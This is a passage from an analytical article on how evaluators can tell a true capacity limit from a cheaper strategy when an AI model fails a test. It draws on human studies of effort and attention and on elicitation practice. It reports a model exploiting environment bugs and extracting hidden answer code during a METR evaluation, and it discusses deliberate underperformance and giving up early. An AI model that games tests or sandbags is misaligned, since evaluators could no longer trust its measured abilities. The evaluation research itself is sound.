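In 1975, Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow described in general terms how performance depends on effort. They called a process resource-limited if more processing effort or memory would improve the result, and data-limited if more would not help, because the quality of the information limits the result. Listening closely helps someone make out a faint voice on a bad telephone line, but only up to a point.

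Smith (2003), in *Course Handout*, reproduces Norman and Bobrow's idealised curve of performance against resources. Performance does not change until resources reach a minimum, when it jumps to a base level. It then climbs steadily and may level off until resources reach a second minimum. After that it climbs again, more and more slowly, until the process becomes data-limited and performance stays flat. The curve ends where the resources run out. Norman and Bobrow thought that "most processes have both data-limited and resource-limited regions", so the labels apply to parts of the curve rather than to whole tasks.

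The flat stretch in the middle can easily mislead an evaluator. In the worked example, performance is 80% for any budget from 1 unit up to just under 5, and 95% from 5 units on. An evaluator who doubled the budget from 2 units to 4 would see no improvement and might conclude that the model had reached its capacity limit. Before drawing that conclusion, the evaluator needs an estimate of how much computation the full solution takes.

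If the resources run out while the curve is still climbing, the system has a capacity limit at the level of computing steps. Mathematicians can sometimes prove this for a transformer that must answer without writing reasoning tokens.

One such case is a version of the shell game. A ball is under one of five cups in a row, and the model gets a list of swaps and has to say where the ball ends up. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer answering in one pass can compute only what a circuit can compute when its depth doesn't grow with the input. Their proof assumes that the precision of the transformer's internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. Following the ball through an arbitrary list of swaps is as hard as any problem in a class called NC1, whose circuits get deeper as the input grows. Complexity theorists generally assume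 that constant-depth circuits can't solve all of those problems, even with the gates this result allows. If they're right, no fixed transformer can find the ball in one pass for lists of every length. The argument doesn't work with four cups, because the possible rearrangements have a simpler structure.

Reasoning tokens can overcome this limit, but higher stakes and further training cannot. A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap has only one easy step to do at a time. The theorem does not rule out success on short lists, so it does not explain why a model loses track after ten swaps. The model may never have learned to do the task in one pass.

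Michael Hahn proved another limit in 2020 without relying on any unproved assumption about circuits. In his idealised transformer, each attention head, the part that fetches information from elsewhere in the text, reads only the position it scores highest. Such a network can't decide for strings of every length whether the number of 1s is odd. Real models spread their attention over many positions, and David Chiang and Peter Cholak later constructed a network that does this and solves the problem. Hahn's proof applies to his idealised transformer, so an evaluator has to check that the tested model resembles it.

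### The predictions side by side

The next table shows what each explanation predicts for four changes. It divides capacity limits by what is missing, and cheaper strategies by whether the system chooses one each time or follows a habit from training. Within a column, cells with the same letter contain the same prediction.

| Explanation | Shortcut made to fail | Stakes raised | More computation allowed | Further training on the full solution |
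|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Score falls (A) | No change (A) | No change (A) | No gain (A) |
| Missing computing steps | Score falls (A) | No change (A) | Score rises (B) | No gain unless the model may write reasoning tokens (A) |
| Missing skill | Score falls (A) | No change (A) | No change (A) | Slow gain |
| Cheaper strategy, weighed up each time | Falls at low stakes (A); holds or rises at higher ones | Jumps at a threshold | Rises if the old budget was too small for the full solution (B); otherwise no change (A) | Quick gain (B) |
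| Cheaper strategy, fixed in training | Score falls (A) | No change (A) | No change (A) | Quick gain (B) |
| Fault in the test | No change (B) | No change (A) | No change (A) | No gain if the answer key is wrong (A); quick gain if only the form of the answers was at fault (B) |
| Deliberate underperformance | No change (B) | Up or down, depending on what the score decides | No change (A) | Quick gain (B) |

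The missing-skill and trained-habit explanations make the same predictions in the first three columns. They differ only in how quickly the model should respond to further training. A model that already has the skill only has to learn when to use it, which should be faster than learning the skill itself from the examples. "Quick" and "slow" mean little without a comparison, such as a model known to lack the skill.

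The column for more computation assumes that the model chooses how much of its allowance to use. A larger allowance raises the limit on computation but doesn't weaken the incentive to save it, so a model that avoided the full solution to save computation will leave the extra tokens unused. If the evaluator could force the model to use 5 units whichever strategy it chose, the shortcut would no longer save computation, and the model should switch to the full solution.

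### Paying people for accuracy

Economists have tested the same predictions on people by varying the reward for a right answer. Their theory of "rational inattention" holds that people gather information as long as the improvement in their decisions outweighs the effort of attending. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean (2014) developed a test of this idea that uses only people's choices, so the experimenter doesn't have to measure attention or know how much effort it takes.

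Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed people 100 balls on a screen and asked whether 49 or 51 were red. The two cases were equally likely. There was no time limit, so anyone could find the answer by counting, but very few did. A right answer earned a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of winning $40. Fifty-two people answered 50 questions at each reward level.

Accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. Caplin and Dean's test has two conditions. First, people must make the best use of whatever information they have, which here means choosing "49" more often when there are 49 red balls. Second, swapping the attention people gave at one reward level with the attention they gave at another must not raise total earnings. In this experiment, that means accuracy must never fall as the reward rises. When participants were tested individually,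 81% showed no significant violation of either condition.

A fixed capacity implies, more strictly, that if people could always have been 75% accurate, they should have been that accurate at the lowest reward too, since attention would take no effort. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) formally tests this. At the lowest reward, people's answers earned them an average of 3.34 percentage points of winning chance per question. They would have earned 3.77 with the attention they gave at the highest reward. This gap shouldn't exist under a fixed capacity, and the paper rejects that hypothesis at the 1% level. The gap is easy to explain if attention takes effort, because the extra attention would have gained people only 0.43 points per question at the lowest reward, while giving the lower level of attention at the highest reward would have lost them about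 8.

Another of Dean and Neligh's experiments produced an effect that a fixed level of attention can't explain. People chose between a safe option and a second option that paid slightly more if there were 51 red balls and less if there were 49. They had so little to gain that looking closely was hardly worthwhile. Dean and Neligh then added a third option that paid a great deal if there were 49 red balls and nothing if there were 51. When there were 51, people chose the second option 56% of the time, up from 28% before the third option was added. The new option had given them a reason to look, and when they looked, they often learned that the second option was best. If attention had stayed the same, adding an option could not have made people choose an existing one more often. The experiment had just 28 participants, but the increase was significant at the 1% level.

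The counting experiment also shows that a large rise in stakes can have little effect. Raising the reward 19-fold improved accuracy by only 8 points, from 67% to 75%, even though everyone could count to 100. Only one of the 200 questions in each session counted for payment, so a right answer was worth about 1 cent on average at the lowest reward and 19 cents at the highest. At the highest reward, going from 67% to perfect accuracy would have earned about 6 cents more per question, and few people will count 100 balls for that. Treating 75% as the limit of human ability would have badly underestimated what people can do.

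A test against fixed capacity also can't rule out costly attention, because the general theory allows some ways of gathering information to have an infinite cost. Accuracy that rises with the reward rules out a fixed capacity, but flat accuracy shows only that any threshold at which accuracy would start to rise is above the highest reward offered.

Caplin and colleagues got mixed results when they applied their test to several other tasks. It rejected a fixed capacity when people judged which of two shapes was more common among 24 polygons, and when 81 people counted between 38 and 42 dots. In the dot task, accuracy was roughly 24 percentage points higher in the top quarter of rewards than in the bottom quarter. When the same people judged whether an angle was 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees, accuracy was no higher in the top quarter than in the bottom, and the test found no evidence against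 a fixed capacity. It also found none in an equation-checking task, but people there were already more than 80% accurate at the lowest reward, and the experiment had only two reward levels.

Counting dots twice catches mistakes, but looking at an angle for longer may not improve the estimate, so the angle task looks data-limited in Norman and Bobrow's sense. Caplin and colleagues also consider whether more effort would have helped but the rewards were too small to motivate it. An evaluator faces the same uncertainty when a model's score doesn't respond to the stakes. Including another task on which the score does respond rules out the possibility that changing the stakes never affects the model's performance.

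### Paying people to remember

Visual working memory, which holds what a person has just seen, is a harder test of the theory because psychologists have long regarded its capacity as fixed. The more items people try to remember, the less precisely they remember each one. The usual explanation is that a fixed amount of some mental resource is divided among more items. *A resource-rational theory of set size effects in human visual working memory* (Van den Berg and Ma, 2018) proposes instead that the brain devotes fewer resources to each item because each one matters less.

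In the experiments they modelled, people briefly saw several coloured or tilted items and then had to reproduce one of them. With N items, the chance that the question concerns any particular one is usually 1/N. In van den Berg and Ma's model, the brain chooses the precision J of each item so as to minimise

$$p\,c(J)+\lambda J,$$

where p is the chance of a question about the item, c(J) is the expected cost of misremembering it, and λ is the cost of a unit of precision. The number of items does not appear in the formula and matters only through p. As an illustration, let the cost of an error be 1/J, the variance of the remembered value. The minimum is then at $J=\sqrt{p/\lambda}$. Going from one item to four halves the precision of each, whereas dividing a fixed supply would cut it to a quarter.

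Van den Berg and Ma fitted the model to nine earlier experiments. In the six where every item was equally likely to be tested, it fit better than a fixed-supply model by an average of 13.9 AIC points per person. The estimated total resource devoted to memory peaked at about three or four items and then declined. The decline is hard to explain with a fixed supply, but it makes sense if each extra item reduces the benefit of remembering the others.

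In the remaining three experiments, some items were more likely to be tested than others, and people remembered those items better. Van den Berg and Ma compared their model with one by Paul Bays, in which the total amount of memory is fixed but the brain divides it in the best way. The average difference in fit was 1.8 points, with a standard error of 2.5, and each model fitted about half of the 47 people better. The comparison supports the view that people divide their memory sensibly, but it doesn't show whether they can use more of it.

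Higher pay should settle that question, because it makes errors on every item more costly. *No effect of monetary reward in a visual working memory task* (van den Berg, Zou and colleagues, 2023) reports three online experiments that tested this, and the results went against the theory. People saw up to eight striped patches for a twentieth of a second and then reproduced the tilt of one. In the first experiment, four groups were offered bonuses of $0, $2, $6 or $10 on top of a $1 payment. Simulations of the resource-rational model predicted smaller errors with larger bonuses, most clearly for large numbers of patches. Among the 154 people in the analysis, the bonus made no visible difference, and the data were 21 times as probable under models without a bonus effect as under models with one.

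The second experiment removed the feedback after each answer, because the feedback might have motivated everyone regardless of pay, and reminded people of the bonus throughout. It again found no effect, though the evidence was weaker, at 2.9 to 1. In the third, every trial displayed a multiplier that doubled or quadrupled the points for some answers. The evidence against an effect was 38 to 1. Van den Berg and colleagues excluded about half of the third experiment's 201 participants for missing attention checks or giving answers they couldn't distinguish from guessing. The exclusions may have removed the people who had the most room to try harder.

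Other studies have found benefits from reward. Manga, Vakli and Vidnyánszky (2020), in *The influence of anticipated monetary incentives on visual working memory performance*, found that money improved precision in younger adults but not in older ones. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence for the Beneficial Effect of Reward on Working Memory*, combined 51 studies with 1,767 participants and concluded that rewards reliably improve working memory. Money helped less than rewards such as praise. The effect was largest when the reward applied to particular items, where people can improve by shifting resources between items. But rewards that applied to a whole trial also helped, a prediction that the null results contradict.

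The two sets of findings differ in scope. The meta-analysis includes verbal tasks, where people can rehearse or use other strategies, and its literature search ended in 2022. Several of the earlier studies also didn't report or find changes in response time, so some of the gains may have come from answering more slowly. By contrast, van den Berg and colleagues describe their own study, in which turning the task into a game raised people's reported motivation and changed their pupil size but didn't improve their memory.

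Display time may explain part of the disagreement. Manga and colleagues showed items one at a time for 800 milliseconds each, while van den Berg and colleagues showed all the patches together for 50 milliseconds. Such a short display may have limited how much people could see, so that extra effort couldn't improve their precision. Display time is unlikely to be the full explanation, because precision still fell as the number of patches increased, even though each patch was visible for just as long. An experiment that varied both display time and pay would show how much display time matters.

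Van den Berg and colleagues conclude that the current evidence favours a memory capacity that experimenters can't change. They also point out that the brain might weigh effort against benefits over a much longer period than an experiment. If evolution or childhood learning set the amount of effort, a $10 bonus wouldn't change it. This is the habit explanation, and in both people and models it predicts, as a hard limit does, that raising the stakes won't improve performance.

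### Objections to the cost account

Rahnev and Denison's complaint about "just-so stories" applies to the worked example, since an analyst who sees a single score of 80% can always find a λ that makes the less demanding strategy the best choice. David Navon made a similar charge against the idea of mental resources in 1984. His paper *Resources—a theoretical soup stone?* argues that many effects psychologists took as signs of a limited resource are just as likely without one. The title refers to the folk tale in which a traveller makes soup from a stone and the villagers supply everything that gives it flavour.

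The charge is partly justified for the memory model. Van den Berg and Ma let both λ and the penalty function for errors vary from person to person. They assumed that the penalty grows as a power of the error's size, and the average exponent was 0.013 in one experiment and 1.87 in another. They expect such differences because people's motivation varies, but minimizing a penalty that hardly depends on the size of the error is a very different goal from minimizing one that grows almost with its square.

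An account that doesn't specify how much weight a system gives to effort can still make firm predictions about how conditions compare. In the worked example, the thresholds for ordinary items, the mix and the variant are in the ratio 3 to 1.5 to 1 whatever λ is, because the ratio depends only on how much accuracy the full computation adds in each condition. If a system switches strategy on ordinary items when a right answer is worth $3, it should switch at $1 on the variant. This prediction assumes that the full computation takes the same effort on both kinds of item, which the evaluator can check if the model writes out its reasoning.

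Dean and Neligh's data show that specific assumptions about cost can also fail. The most popular version of rational inattention assumes that the cost is proportional to the information gained, as Claude Shannon defined it. This implies that the logarithm of the odds of a right answer grows in proportion to the reward. People were 71% accurate at the 40-point level, so the theory predicts about 90% accuracy at 95 points, but they were only 75% accurate. Averaging over people with different costs can create such a shortfall, but the same pattern appeared within individuals. Of 221 comparisons between reward levels, accuracy rose significantly too slowly for the theory in 66 and too fast in only 8.

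In a reply to Lieder and Griffiths, Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues argued that some errors pose a different problem because they go in the opposite direction from those a rational system with limited resources should make. When someone lifts two objects of equal weight but different sizes, the smaller one feels heavier. Most people expect the larger object to weigh more, so a system that saved effort by relying on its expectations should feel the larger one as heavier. Their other example is belief polarisation, in which people who read evidence against their view end up holding it more strongly.

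Defenders of rationality have answers to both cases. In a model by Megan Peters and colleagues, the perceiver also estimates how dense the objects are, and the weight illusion follows from rational inference. Alan Jern and colleagues showed that two people with different background assumptions can rationally diverge in their beliefs after seeing the same evidence. Both answers rely on giving the person richer beliefs. Saving effort plays no part in them, so they don't show that limited resources explain the errors.

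The direction of an error is also useful evidence about a model. A model that recalls the usual number of legs will answer "two" for a three-legged peacock. Neither careful counting nor that shortcut explains an answer of "one".

The most serious objection for AI models is that a trained network may not save any computation by taking a shortcut. A single pass takes the same amount of arithmetic with either strategy in the worked example, so the threshold would fall to zero and a system choosing for itself would always pick the more accurate strategy. If a model takes a shortcut within a single pass when the same network could have run the full solution, it can't be doing so to save computation on that question.

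One reply points to reasoning tokens, which take time and money. The model's operator pays for them, so they affect the model's behaviour only if training rewarded short answers or otherwise penalized using tokens. The other reply is that the shortcut saves effort in training, and there is some evidence that training responds to incentives. Caplin and colleagues describe training a program to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays under different penalties for errors. The program's predictions failed the test for a fixed capacity but satisfied the two conditions for costly attention, much like the answers of people counting balls.

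To call a learned shortcut resource-rational, a researcher would have to measure how much more training the full solution takes and show that the gain in accuracy wasn't worth the extra training.

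## Checking for faults in the test and weak elicitation

Before investigating whether a model failed because it took a shortcut, an evaluator should check whether a faulty test or a poor set-up caused the failure. Organisations that test models for dangerous abilities already do much of this work as part of elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, examples, extra computation or training to bring out a model's best performance.

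### What evaluators do with a failed run

METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, has evaluators read the transcript of each failed run and classify the failure. Some failures are spurious, such as when the software around the model cuts off the instructions, or when the model refuses on ethical grounds or submits unchecked work with most of its token budget unused. The evaluator fixes these problems and reruns the task, or counts the run as a success. Muddled reasoning about a difficult technical concept counts as a real failure. The evaluator can try to fix it on a separate set of practice tasks, but can't correct it in the final test.

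METR's spurious failures include giving up early and attempting an easier version of the task, both of which take less effort than the full task. Spurious failures tend to recur in the same direction, and an attentive person can spot them without expert knowledge. Answering "2" when asked how many legs a three-legged peacock has fits this description. But a model that can't make out the third leg would give the same answer just as regularly, so an evaluator could mistake a real limit for a spurious failure. METR offered its categories as informed guesses and had not confirmed them by experiment. METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that sorting failures wrongly can make the final estimate too low or too high.

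*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is a checklist for the same work. Researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, repair glaring failures, and work through prompting techniques and tools. They may also generate several answers and keep the best, or have copies of the model criticise one another. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would have. It also considers which techniques different kinds of attacker could use. AISI's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) gives preliminary results from studying the thousands of transcripts its evaluations produce.

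The public checklist *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that AI companies give the model internet access, a code interpreter, and many attempts where the threat allows them, and that they search the transcripts for spurious failures. It also asks companies to give outside testers a version of the model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI did something close to this when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR received the final model, a version labelled "railfree", access to the raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's software for running the model as an agent.

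Even with this access, METR's result depended heavily on how it scored cheating. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if these attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR does not consider its test reliable in the range of the higher figure.

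Cheating is a clear case of a model using an easier strategy, and it doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. Scoring the run as a failure treats the shortcut as evidence that the model couldn't do the task, while scoring it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the run can also bias the results, because the remaining tasks are those where the model found no exploit or didn't look for one.

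Limited time also restricts what evaluators can find. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 models, a small amount of work on the agent software raised performance substantially, and many failures still looked fixable when the access period ended. METR therefore couldn't confidently put an upper bound on the models' abilities. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, notes that people have sometimes brought out hidden abilities long after a model's release. More recently, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on public models, reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

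### Answer formats, doubtful items and extra demands

The quickest check is to read a sample of the failed answers and count how many contain the correct one. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that seemed to lose much of its reasoning ability after additional training. Its score on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, fell by 47% to 25.14, although it improved on nearly every other benchmark. The transcripts showed that the model often gave the correct answer and then kept writing. During the additional training, the developers had switched off the part of the training signal that teaches a model when to stop. Restoring that part without changing the training data raised the score to 66.44, above its level before the additional training.

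This fault was partly in the model, which had failed to learn when to stop, but it had nothing to do with the ability BBH is meant to measure. The clue was the abnormally long answers, which an evaluator who looked only at the score would have missed.

Other extra demands are harder to see. Models appear worse at judging whether a sentence is grammatical when asked directly than when tested by the probabilities they assign to its words. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank showed in 2024 that more demanding tests similarly lower performance on analogical reasoning, reflective reasoning and word prediction. Performance fell most for models with fewer parameters and less training data. A demanding format can therefore exaggerate the difference in ability between small and large models, and make an ability appear to emerge suddenly as models grow.

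Hu and Frank propose testing the same ability in a less demanding way. If the score rises, the extra demand explains part of the failure. However, an easier format may also make guessing or a shortcut work more often. A model that can't count legs has little chance of writing the right number for an unusual animal, but by guessing it will pick the right one from two options half the time. The evaluator has to subtract any gain from guessing or shortcuts before crediting the model with the ability.

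An item can also be faulty because nobody could reasonably pass it. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations with people in a suicidal or self-harm crisis. Clinicians wrote the users' messages and decided on weighted criteria for each reply, such as directing the person to a suitable crisis service. On criteria that asked for a safety disclaimer, 22 of the models scored between 5.4% and 10.9%. However, one model satisfied 84.6% of these criteria, and reference answers that the clinicians had written or revised satisfied 98.7% of all criteria in the benchmark. This suggests that the low scores were not caused by criteria that were badly worded or impossible to meet.

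These figures show that a good reply can meet the criteria, but not that the test is fair, because the clinicians could see the criteria when they prepared their answers and the models could not. A model therefore had to work out what the examiners wanted as well as how to help. Longer replies also had more chances to meet a criterion. The leading model wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and a statistical adjustment for length moved it from first place to seventh. Rein and colleagues think this adjustment probably goes too far, because including a crisis line or a safety plan makes a reply longer.

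Sometimes the model's answer never reaches the evaluator. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of its attempts, and each of these scored zero. The evidence pointed to a content filter on the service the testers used to reach the model, though Rein and colleagues couldn't tell who operated it. The next version, Fable 5.1, returned empty replies much less often and scored 71.6%, up from 69.4%. But on the 668 conversations that both versions answered, Fable 5.1 scored lower, with 72.6% against 74.9%. The overall score rose because the newer version answered more often, so someone comparing only the overall scores would have wrongly concluded that the model had become better at supporting people in a crisis.

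### How much repeated failure shows

If the format is sound, the evaluator can ask again. The bound of 2.3% that *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* draws from 128 straight failures is one case of a general rule. After *n* failures in a row, the highest success rate *p* that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

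The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. To lower the bound to 1 in 1,000, the evaluator would need about 3,000 failures.

A success rate of 2% matters if the user can recognise a success. A model with that rate has about a 7.5% chance of failing all 128 attempts in an evaluation, but a user who makes 300 attempts will almost certainly get a correct answer. This is a real ability when the task is to write code that either runs or doesn't, but it's much less useful when checking each answer is as hard as producing one.

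Combining failures across problems gives a tighter bound on a model's average success rate. If a model fails 30 problems 128 times each, it has failed 3,840 times, and its average success rate across the problems is below 0.08%. The bound for any single problem is still 2.3%, so the model might succeed nearly that often on one problem and never on the rest.

Successes need checking too, because a model given enough attempts can guess the right answer. On a question with four options, a right answer in 128 attempts is not evidence of ability, since random guessing would almost certainly produce one. Even on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 128 random guesses would include the right one about 12% of the time. Li and colleagues tested a model on the 2026 AIME papers, and it solved none of the problems in 128 attempts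 at each. After they trained it on the kinds of steps it had trouble with, it solved 26.67% of the problems within 128 attempts. Guessing could account for some of those successes, which is a reason to check the working as well as the final answer.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, but Fable 5's blank replies were not. The model ran at a setting that varies its wording, and it never produced the same text twice on the 652 conversations it answered in all three runs. But 46 conversations were blank in all three runs, at the same points. If a filter blocks a question every time, more attempts add no information, and a fixed habit can have the same effect.

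### Supplying the missing steps

More attempts at a task with several steps won't reveal which step went wrong. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, the September 2026 paper that separates natural from intrinsic capability, describes an experiment for finding that step. Its benchmark breaks 10 tasks involving images or video into 46 smaller ones and records which depend on which. For each earlier step, the experimenter can give the model the correct answer in the prompt, give it a wrong one, or let it work out the answer itself. A change in the final result shows the effect of that step.

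The paper reports results for 12 models. The table gives average accuracy on steps that depend on earlier ones, first without help and then when the models are given the correct answers to those earlier steps.

| Kind of step | Unaided | Earlier answers supplied | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 59% | 80% | about 51% |
| Spatial | 56% | 67% | 25% |
| Temporal | 46% | 61% | 28% |
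| Cognitive | 41% | 72% | 54% |

More than half of the models' errors at the cognitive steps came from earlier steps. An evaluator who saw only the unaided results, where the models looked weakest at these steps, would naturally have blamed their reasoning. Spatial and temporal errors mostly remained with help, so they more likely reflect a real limit in the step itself.

An evaluator rarely has to supply every earlier answer. Supplying only the most useful one gave 84% of the improvement from supplying them all. Often, this wasn't the answer to the step the model found hardest. In one task with six parts, the models were least accurate on the fifth, but supplying the answer to the second raised final accuracy from 27% to 65%. On tasks with many interdependent steps, supplying the most useful answer gave 76% of the full improvement, while supplying the answer to the lowest-scoring step gave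 only 36%. So testing each step separately and correcting the weakest isn't a reliable substitute for the experiment.

Inserting wrong answers lowered accuracy on perception and spatial steps for all 12 models, as expected, but raised it on cognitive steps for 10 of the 12. In long chains of actions, from about the fourteenth step onwards, a wrong earlier answer helped as much as a right one. Because those answers were false, the information in them can't explain the improvement. Perhaps the model used the inserted question and answer to identify which intermediate steps to consider, and then did more of the work itself. If so, part of the gain that seems to reveal a missing prerequisite comes from a change of strategy.

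The experiment doesn't establish this, and its two kinds of help weren't perfectly matched. Correct answers often came with boxes or paths drawn on the image, while wrong answers were text only. To separate the two effects, an evaluator should include a condition that names the earlier steps but gives no answers. When the supplied answers do fix a failure, the evaluator still has to find out whether the model was unable to do the step they replaced or skipped it.

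### Can the model recognise a better answer?

Rein and colleagues investigated this using the models' own judgements. They took failed criteria from 120 of the crisis conversations and retested 22 of the 25 models. They showed each model its own reply beside a clinician's reply that met the criterion, in random order and without labels, and asked which was the better message to send. In a separate condition, they also showed the model the criterion and asked which reply satisfied it.

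Rein and colleagues left one model out of the final analysis because it often couldn't distinguish a deliberately weak reply from a good one. The table breaks down the weight of the criteria that the other 21 models failed.

| What the model did | Share of the lost weight |
|---|---|
| Found the satisfactory reply when shown the criterion, but hadn't preferred it | 85.0% |
| Preferred the satisfactory reply and named what its own had lacked | 7.1% |
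| Preferred the satisfactory reply without naming what was missing | 3.9% |
| Couldn't find the satisfactory reply even when shown the criterion | 4.1% |

Only about 4% of the lost weight came from criteria that the models couldn't recognise in a finished text. So most of the failures can't be explained by a limit on the models' ability to understand the criteria.

A model that picks the better of two replies may not be able to write a satisfactory one itself, since choosing between two texts is easier than producing the better one. Rein and colleagues tested this in 300 conversations where a model had preferred the clinician's reply and named the missing element. They gave the model its own explanation and asked for the reply it would now send. The new reply met the criterion only 53.2% of the time, even though the model had shown the most understanding in these cases.

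They didn't run the same test on the 85% of cases where the models had preferred their own replies. The most direct way to find out whether a model can meet the criterion would be to give it the criterion and ask it to write a new reply. Success would show that the original omission wasn't due to a capacity limit, but failure would be harder to interpret, for the same reasons that the original omission is.

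The 85% may also mix several things. Some of it seems to be disagreement about what good support looks like. When the missing item was a practical resource such as a crisis line, 39.4% of the models' explanations defended the omission, compared with 5.3% for criteria about compassion. A model that leaves out a crisis line because it judges that the line would not help has applied a different standard from the one used in scoring. It has not reached a limit or saved any effort. Which standard is right is for clinicians to decide.

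Style also affected the models' choices. Models chose the alternative to their own reply 10.4% of the time when it was the clinician's, and 34.0% of the time when it was a satisfactory reply from another model. Some of their apparent disagreement with the criteria was therefore a response to the clinicians' writing style. Length wasn't the main reason, because models still chose their own reply 92.8% of the time when the two replies were similar in length.

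The probe can't show why a model left something out. A model may defend an omission it made from habit, just as people may find reasons afterwards for things they did without thinking. Its explanation is evidence about how it judges finished replies, but only weak evidence about how it wrote them.

### How far published failures can be trusted

Evaluators and policymakers learn of many failures from published papers, which often omit the details these checks require. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used a language model to extract information from 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law, coding, education and science. It compared the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing, using an index of general capability on which GPT-5 scores 150.

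The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Most papers don't give a test date, so the audit assumed 180 days before publication, and the size of the gap depends on that guess. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may be more careful than average in other ways, so the true median for the whole literature could lie between the two figures or outside them.

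The audited papers reported elicitation poorly. Of the papers the audit could read in full that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% said whether the mode was on. Of those that tested a model that could use tools, only 5.6% said whether it had access to them. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a failure came from the model or from its settings. The elicitation may still have been adequate, since a researcher may have switched reasoning on and not mentioned it.

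About half of the abstracts (52.5%) stated conclusions about AI or language models in general rather than the models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor also found that, in fields where a comparison with people would be expected, 8.9% of papers tested a model at least 12 points behind the best, had weak or undisclosed elicitation, and drew a general conclusion about AI without any human comparison.

These figures cover all evaluation papers, including those that report success. The audit found no significant difference in model age between papers with negative and positive conclusions. However, relying on an older model weakens a claim of inability more than a claim of ability. If an old model with a bare prompt can do a task, a newer one with tools very probably can too, but the old model's failure is weak evidence that the newer one would fail.

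Gringras and Salahshoor use a benchmark of software repairs to illustrate how losses might add up. They start from a strong model's score of 80.8% under good conditions and arrive at 9.9% after nine successive downgrades. This drop doesn't measure the effect of elicitation alone. Only three of the nine steps rest on direct comparisons, and each of those also changes the model. They didn't rerun any of the published tests, so nobody knows how many of the reported failures would disappear with a current model and better elicitation.

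### Why a better score doesn't reveal the strategy

A failure that persists after all of these checks can still come from a shortcut. Ordinary elicitation is meant to raise the score, and on many tests the shortcut scores best.

Suppose a test has 1,000 animal pictures, 10 of which show an unusual number of legs. A model that recalls the usual number for each animal gets 990 right. If the evaluator finds a prompt that makes the model count every time, and its counts are correct 98% of the time, it gets about 980 right. An evaluator who keeps the highest-scoring prompt will discard the one that made the model count, and will report that the model fails on unusual animals even after careful elicitation.

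A rise in the score can also mislead. If the prompt warns that some pictures have been edited, the model may start to answer "three" for any bird that looks odd. This would improve its score on three-legged peacocks without any counting, but the model would get a four-legged peacock wrong. A prompt can work for reasons the evaluator didn't intend, as when wrong hints helped with cognitive steps.

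If no prompt helps, the model may lack the skill, or it may have a habit that the prompts didn't interrupt. To find out whether the model was recalling or counting, the evaluator has to check its answers on the 10 unusual pictures separately, because recall gets none of them right and counting gets nearly all of them.

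## Building task variants on which the cheaper strategy fails

Ten unusual pictures are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. If the model gets 4 of them right, its true rate could be anywhere between about 12% and 74%. The evaluator has to make more such pictures, designed so that a wrong answer shows how the model reached it.

The evaluator first describes the suspected shortcut precisely enough to predict its answer to every item. For example, "the model recalls the usual number of legs for the species" predicts "two" for every peacock, whereas "the model isn't looking properly" is too vague to predict any answer. The evaluator then measures how well the shortcut alone would score on the ordinary test, and creates new items on which it gives a definite wrong answer but the intended task is no harder than before. Finally, the evaluator adds a control set that needs the same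 ability and offers no shortcut, such as plain circles to count. If a model can't count the circles either, recalling facts about animals can't be the whole explanation.

Models pick up such shortcuts because training favours any rule that gets the training examples right, whether or not the developers intended it. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

### How far the shortcut gets alone

If an evaluator suspects that a model answers without using the picture, they can remove the picture and measure the model's accuracy. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Watch Before You Answer*, giving seven models the questions and answer options from three tests of video understanding, but not the videos. The table shows the accuracy of three of the models.

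| Model, without the video | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5 | 48.2% | 41.0% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3% | 52.7% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can answer 40 to 60% of the questions from the text alone. That range includes lucky guesses. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest with a success rate of *g*, its score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, so

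$$k=\frac{s-g}{1-g}.$$

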